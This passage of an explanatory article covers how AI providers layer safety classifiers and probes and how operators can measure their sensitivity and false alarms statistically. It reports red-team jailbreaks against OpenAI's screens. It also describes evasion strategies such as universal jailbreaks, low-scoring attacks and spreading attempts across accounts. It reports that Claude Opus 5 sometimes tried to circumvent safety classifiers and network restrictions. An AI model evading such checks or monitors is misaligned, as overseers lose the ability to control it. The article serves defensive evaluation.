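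Several groups of red-teamers tested GPT-5's safeguards. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours on the version for developers and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Only three of these produced specific, actionable information, and OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked all three.

Participants recruited through Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, submitted 277 reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types of jailbreak and examined ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two turned out not to be harmful.

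If the 58 harmful examples were independent, the result would imply that the monitor blocks at least 94% of such answers. But the monitor is likely to block or miss ten examples of one jailbreak type together. If each type is counted once, the monitor blocked six out of six, which is compatible with it blocking only 54% of types in general.

Testers with more information had more success. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had access to the monitor's design, the content policy and the monitor's written reasoning, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI said it was patching this jailbreak. In 80 hours, the research organisation FAR.AI found only a possible way past the whole system, and it noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

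### The newer OpenAI screen

The first stage became an OR rule with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI runs an updated version of the older classifiers together with topic classifiers that read the model's activations, and escalates content if any of them flags it. To avoid the second stage, an attacker now has to get past all of them. This combination fits the theory well, because false alarms from the OR rule mostly use extra computing, while the AND rule applies where a false alarm would block an answer.

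For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that monitor the answer as the model writes it. If one flags the answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or resumes it. Because only flagged answers are paused, the operator can check suspect content before the user sees it without slowing every answer.

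According to OpenAI, the reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. Four private red-teaming companies were told which stage had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met the severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that helped with developing cyberattacks, after which it added countermeasures. The two results are consistent because OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

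SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, measured both kinds of error by recording how often the model and its safeguards together refused requests.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests that should be refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused, of harmless requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra refuses many more of the dangerous requests than Sol, but also nearly five times as many harmless ones. If the scores behind these decisions were normally distributed with equal spread, the harmful and harmless averages would be 2.7 standard deviations apart for Sol and 2.6 for Astra. Astra therefore seems to have a lower cut-off for refusing rather than a better ability to tell the two apart. A lower cut-off may still be the right choice for a model with more dangerous abilities. The harmless requests in a biosecurity test are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

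### Gemini and Claude Opus 5

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their best probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier.

They report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and they cite work suggesting that doing so may be impossible. Their cascade's advantage on fixed test sets is therefore not evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. They suggest combining probes with measures that look at a user's overall behaviour.

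Anthropic has also applied its two-stage design to cybersecurity. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a probe screens all of Claude Opus 5's traffic and passes suspect conversations to a trained language model classifier. Anthropic announced that the new safeguards intervene 85% less often than the old ones, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. On a benchmark called FrontierBench, the share of tasks that triggered the safeguards fell from 42% to 5%.

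Part of this fall comes from a rule change. NeuralTrust explains that the safeguards now let all users search for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers need more often. Some requests that were once correctly flagged may now count as harmless. As with the revised Fable 5 biology classifier, the fall alone therefore doesn't show whether sensitivity changed.

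The model, as well as the user, may try to get around the screen. Anthropic found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and were aimed at finishing the user's task. A probe might be harder for a model to evade than a classifier that reads its text, but red-team tests with human attackers don't measure whether it is.

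### From exchanges to accounts

Content moderation often adds a stage that judges the account instead of each message. OpenAI says it sends accounts that reach a set level of risk to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. The company can then restrict, suspend or ban the account. This is another AND cascade, but a slower one, because the operator doesn't have to decide before the user sees an answer.

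Repeated attempts help an attacker get past a single check, but here they make the attacker more likely to be caught. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. In the running example, suppose the attacker evades A so often that it escalates only 5% of the harmful exchanges and the AND cascade flags 4.5%. After 100 attempts, there is a 94% chance that at least two have been flagged. A harmless user with 1,000 exchanges has a 0.12% chance of two flags, if false alarms are independent.

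Flags won't be independent for every user. A virologist may ask hundreds of questions that resemble dangerous ones and would collect flags much faster than the average user. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is a coarse way to handle this kind of work and offers vetted researchers a separate access programme.

Attackers can also weaken the method. Someone who spreads attempts over many accounts leaves fewer flags on each, and OpenAI lists this among the threats it plans for. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it makes the misses dependent. If the attacker finds a technique that the screen always misses, the next hundred exchanges may raise no flags. The operator's best chance is then to notice the earlier failed attempts. GPT-5's red-teamers left many of those, since the system blocked them on average once every four messages.

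## Sampling and labelling

A jailbreak that the screen always misses never appears among the flagged exchanges. Finding it, or learning how much harm gets through, requires labelling exchanges that the screen passed. Careful labelling is slow, so an operator can label only a small sample of the traffic.

### The limits of a flag rate

The flag rate costs nothing to measure, but it mixes three unknown quantities:

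flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

In the running example, B alone flags about 1,090 exchanges per million, 90 of them harmful. If a new jailbreak halved B's sensitivity, the count would fall to about 1,045. The count also varies by chance from one million exchanges to the next, with a standard deviation of about 33. Over a month the fall would be detectable, but a 4.5% drop in the false positive rate would produce the same fall. A flag rate such as the 0.050% from Anthropic's shadow deployment therefore sets an upper limit on the false positive rate but gives no information about sensitivity or precision.

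Social media companies have the same problem when they publish the number of posts they remove. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that removals of hate speech can rise because there is more of it, because moderation is stricter, or because the policy has changed.

A very low flag rate can also mean that the screen is broken. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's automated quality check on an agent that takes food orders. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. A language model judge often detected such defects, but the program that issued the verdict never used the judge's scores or notes. An operator can test for faults like this by sending known harmful exchanges through the complete system.

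### Auditing unflagged exchanges

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because the operator only has to label the flagged exchanges. The AND cascade in the running example flags about 136 exchanges per million. Labelling all 136 would give a precision of about 63%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 71%.

Sensitivity is much harder to estimate. Classifier A leaves about 950,000 exchanges per million unflagged, and five of them are harmful. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged exchanges contains 0.05 harmful ones on average, so about 95% of such audits contain none and give an estimated sensitivity of exactly 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes this problem for document searches. If the audit contains one harmful exchange, scaling up to all the unflagged exchanges gives an estimate of 95 misses and a sensitivity of 50%. The true sensitivity is 95%, but an audit of this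 size can only give an estimate of 100%, or of 50% or less.

An audit that finds no harmful exchanges still limits how many the classifier could plausibly have missed. If a share r of the unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance of finding none in n labels is about e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is 3. The 95% upper bound on r is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 10,000 labels, the bound is 0.03%, or 285 misses among A's unflagged exchanges. Since A caught 95 harmful exchanges, its sensitivity could be as low as 25%.

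Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within 20% takes about 96,000 labels. The accuracy depends on the number of harmful items found, which has to be about 96 here. At five misses per million exchanges, the operator would have to label every unflagged exchange among about 19 million to find that many.

### Sampling by score

With stratified sampling, the operator can use labels more efficiently by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely. The operator divides the unflagged exchanges into groups, or strata, by classifier score, labels a random sample from each, and weights each labelled exchange by its group's size divided by the number of labels in that group.

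Suppose the AND cascade has screened ten million exchanges, catching 855 of the 1,000 harmful ones and missing 145. The table shows an audit with 50,000 labels. The split between the last two groups is hypothetical.

| Group | Exchanges | Harmful (unknown to the operator) | Labels | Weight | Harmful items found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated by A, cleared by B | 500,000 | 95 | 20,000 | 25 | 4 | 100 |
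| Passed by A, score just below the cut-off | 500,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Passed by A, lower score | 9,000,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 450 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 150 misses, which gives a sensitivity of 855 / 1,005, or 85%. Without the weights, finding five misses in 50,000 labels would give an estimate of 1,000 misses and a sensitivity of 46%.

A random audit of the same size would find no misses about half the time, and its estimate of the number of misses would have a standard error of about 170, compared with 94 for the stratified audit. Even 94 is large relative to 145 misses. A range of one standard error either side of 145 corresponds to a sensitivity between 78% and 94%.

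Published savings are similar or smaller. Wei and colleagues simulated audits of a keyword filter for toxic comments, where 4.1% of the comments that passed the filter were toxic. The best version of stratified sampling needed about half as many labels as random sampling. In samples from six Reddit forums, it needed 15% to 42% fewer. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports that, on text in which few paragraphs discussed wages, sampling equally from ten score bands reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

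A poor classifier makes the groups less useful but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide what is harmful. The best number of labels for each group is proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. When harm is rare, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the group's harmful share. Wei and colleagues estimate it from a small pilot sample. When harm is very rare, most pilot samples will contain no harmful items, so the operator has to guess.

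The estimate is still least certain for the group with the lowest scores. Finding one harmful exchange there would have added 450 misses to the estimate and reduced the sensitivity to 59%. Even with none found in 20,000 labels, there could be up to 1,350 misses, which would mean a sensitivity of about 36%. Exchanges that use a jailbreak designed to get a low score from A would fall in this group.

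Running B on a sample of the exchanges A passed can help find harmful ones that A missed. If B checks a random 500,000 of those 9.5 million exchanges and its errors are independent of A's, it flags about 500 harmless exchanges and two or three harmful ones. Finding that many harmful exchanges by labelling at random would take about 450,000 labels. The check uses 50 million units of computing, nearly as much as the cascade used on all ten million exchanges, and it can't find a jailbreak that also gets past B.

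### Verification bias

Many operators will label flagged exchanges and few others, which makes sensitivity look higher than it is. Medical researchers call this verification bias. The AND cascade's true sensitivity is 85.5%. If reviewers label only its final flags, its sensitivity appears to be 100%, because the cascade caught every harmful exchange they know of. If they label everything A escalates, including what B cleared, its sensitivity appears to be 85.5 / 95, or 90%.

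Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100, of whom 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

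The usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, applies the results of the checked cases to the unchecked ones:

sensitivity = f × h₁ / (f × h₁ + (1 − f) × h₀)

Here f is the flag rate, h₁ is the harmful share of the flagged items that reviewers checked, and h₀ is the harmful share of the unflagged items they checked. In the example, f is 100/500, h₁ is 50/75 and h₀ is 5/40, so the estimated sensitivity falls from 91% to 57%. The corresponding formula for specificity raises the estimate from 58% to 91%.

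The correction assumes that, among items with the same screening result, whether an item is checked doesn't depend on whether it is harmful. Random sampling within each group guarantees this, but following up suspicions doesn't. Suppose investigators check 1,000 exchanges that A left unflagged, all from suspended accounts, and find two harmful ones. The formula would then give estimates of 1,900 misses per million exchanges and about 5% sensitivity for A.

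The stratified audit above uses the same principle with more groups. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes versions for two and three screening tests. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) also discusses an alternative that weights each checked item by one over its probability of being checked. This suits an operator who knows those probabilities from the audit's design.

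No correction can make up for a shortage of known misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected area under the ROC curve was about as uncertain as in a study of 100 people who all had the test.

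*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) models this bias for two tests in series, based on a breast cancer trial. Women with a negative mammogram get an MRI scan, and a positive result on either test leads to a biopsy. If both are negative, researchers find a cancer only if the woman happens to have surgery that reveals it, which has a 10% chance in the model. The scan's true sensitivity is 86%, but this design inflates the estimate by 12% in relative terms, to about 96%. If every woman had the scan and no mammogram, the inflation would be 14%.

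The series design reduces the inflation slightly because the scan is judged only on the cancers that the mammogram missed, which may be harder to detect. In the model, the mammogram misses 31% of cancers and both tests miss 9%, so the scan catches 22 of every 31 that reach it, or 71%. An operator who relied on the observed 96% would greatly overestimate how many of the mammogram's misses the scan would catch.

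Ringham and colleagues' design corresponds to an OR cascade. In an AND cascade, labels on B's inputs measure B's sensitivity only on harmful exchanges that A caught. Before escalating more traffic, the operator also needs to know how well B would detect the harmful exchanges that A missed, which these labels can't measure.

Verification bias can also distort a comparison between classifiers. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* gives an example in which one test was positive for 43 people with the disease, but only 23 of them had the examination that could confirm it. Everyone positive on the other test had that examination, and the bias reversed the order of the two ROC curves. If an operator compares a new probe with A using labels from A's flags, the comparison leaves out the harmful exchanges that only the new probe catches.

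### Verifying a false positive rate

The false positive rate is easier to verify because harmless exchanges are plentiful and reviewers need to label only those the screen flags. By the rule of three, a screen that raises no false alarm on 60,000 harmless exchanges has a false positive rate below about 0.005%, with 95% confidence. One false alarm raises the bound to 0.008%.

If the classifiers' errors are independent, 0.005% is also the AND cascade's expected false-alarm rate in the running example. A cascade with that rate would raise three false alarms on average in 60,000 harmless exchanges and would have a 5% chance of raising none. The operator therefore needs a much larger test to confirm the rate. An estimate accurate to within 20% takes about 96 false alarms, or 1.9 million harmless exchanges. The operator can collect these from live traffic in two days at a million exchanges a day,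 and reviewers would have to label about 260 flags.

These bounds hold only if the exchanges are unrelated. If 1,000 users contribute 60 similar exchanges each, the sample contains less information than 60,000 unrelated exchanges would. The sample must also resemble the traffic on which the screen will run.

### Sampling error in the cut-offs

Choosing a cut-off from data introduces a similar error. Suppose an operator scores 100,000 harmless exchanges with B and sets the cut-off so that it flags 100 of them, a false positive rate of 0.1%. The true rate could be from about 0.08% to 0.12%, or 800 to 1,200 false alarms per million exchanges. For the normal-score B, sensitivity would range from about 44% to 49%. With only 10,000 exchanges, ten would lie above the cut-off, and the true rate could be from 0.05% to 0.17%. The operator needs fresh data to check the rate, because the rate measured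 on the data used to choose the cut-off will always be exactly 0.1%.

An error in either stage's cut-off affects the whole cascade. Under the AND rule, the two stages' false positive rates multiply, so the overall rate is 10% too high if one stage's rate is 10% too high, and 21% too high if both are. Under the OR rule, the rates nearly add, so a given percentage error matters more in the larger rate.

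In the running example, B's cut-off is the main concern. A's cut-off escalates 5% of 100,000 harmless exchanges, or 5,000, so the standard error of A's escalation rate is about 1.4% of that rate. But only those 5,000 exchanges are available for setting B's cut-off, and a rate of 0.1% leaves five above it. The overall false positive rate, nominally 0.005%, could be anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.010%.

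The operator could instead set B's cut-off on all 100,000 exchanges, which reduces the standard error of B's false-alarm rate to 10%. But the operator could then calculate the cascade's overall false-alarm rate only by assuming that the two classifiers' false alarms are independent. To get the same accuracy without that assumption, the operator needs about 100 false alarms from the complete cascade, which takes two million harmless exchanges.

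### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

If the operator knows a screen's error rates, solving the flag-rate equation for the base rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The denominator equals the Youden index. Epidemiologists use this estimate in disease surveys, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when a language model grades another model's answers.

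At a base rate of one in 10,000, the estimate is extremely sensitive to the false positive rate. The table shows the estimate calculated from B's flag rate of 0.109%.

| Assumed specificity of B | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 99.91% | 0.021% |
| 99.90% (true value) | 0.010% |
| 99.89% | −0.001% |

A change of 0.01 percentage points in specificity, which is the standard error from a test on 100,000 harmless exchanges, either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. A's specificity matters just as much. An error of 0.1 percentage points in it would shift the estimate from A's flag rate by about 0.11 percentage points, eleven times the true base rate.

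Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the Youden index before trusting such corrections, because the variance grows with one over the square of the index. This check is sensible when a language model grades answers and many are right and many wrong, but it is not enough for rare harm, since B has an index of 0.90 and the estimate still fails. Fiedler also shows that error rates measured on one model's answers can be wrong for another's, and that correcting with them can reverse which model seems better.

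Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when the flag rate is below the false positive rate. A small error in specificity could then lead an AI service to report that it has no harmful traffic. If the screen flags nothing because it doesn't work, as in Zhang and colleagues, no correction can recover the true rate of harmful traffic from the flag rate.

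The operator can do better by labelling flags, because

base rate = flag rate × precision / sensitivity

For the AND cascade, this gives 0.0136% × 63% / 0.855, or 0.01%. A 10% error in the precision changes the result by 10%, while a 10% error in B's false positive rate changes the Rogan-Gladen estimate by about 100%. The calculation still requires a sensitivity estimate from an audit or a test set.

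### Wrong labels

Reviewers make mistakes too, and these can outnumber the true positives when true positives are rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly label one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful in the random audit of 10,000 exchanges that A left unflagged. They would report about ten misses, although the audit contains only 0.05 real ones on average. Scaling up would give an estimate of 950 misses per million exchanges and a sensitivity of 9%, when the true sensitivity is 95%.

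Labelling errors among flagged exchanges distort measured precision less when precision is high. With a 5% error rate on both harmful and harmless exchanges, the AND cascade's measured precision falls only from 63% to 62%. B alone flags about eleven harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so the same error rate raises its measured precision from 8.3% to 12.4%.

A test set of supposedly harmless exchanges may contain a few harmful ones. Suppose an operator samples 60,000 random exchanges from live traffic and treats them all as harmless. About six will be harmful, and the cascade will flag about five of those. Counting these five as false alarms raises the measured false positive rate from 0.005% to 0.0135%, so a reviewer should check every flagged exchange.

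Some statistical methods don't need perfect labels. Fanshawe and colleagues describe latent class models, which treat each case's true status as unknown and infer error rates from how the tests agree and disagree. These models generally need at least three tests on each case or outside information about the error rates, and many assume errors are independent.

A more direct remedy is to have a second reviewer check every exchange that the first labels harmful. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers reported 147 suspected defects, and a second check designed to refute each one confirmed only 85. A second review forms an AND cascade with the first, so it removes false labels but can't recover harmful exchanges that the first reviewer overlooked. It may also leave too many false labels. If the second reviewer rejected 95% of the ten false labels in the random audit, an average of 0.5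 would remain, still ten times the expected number of real misses.
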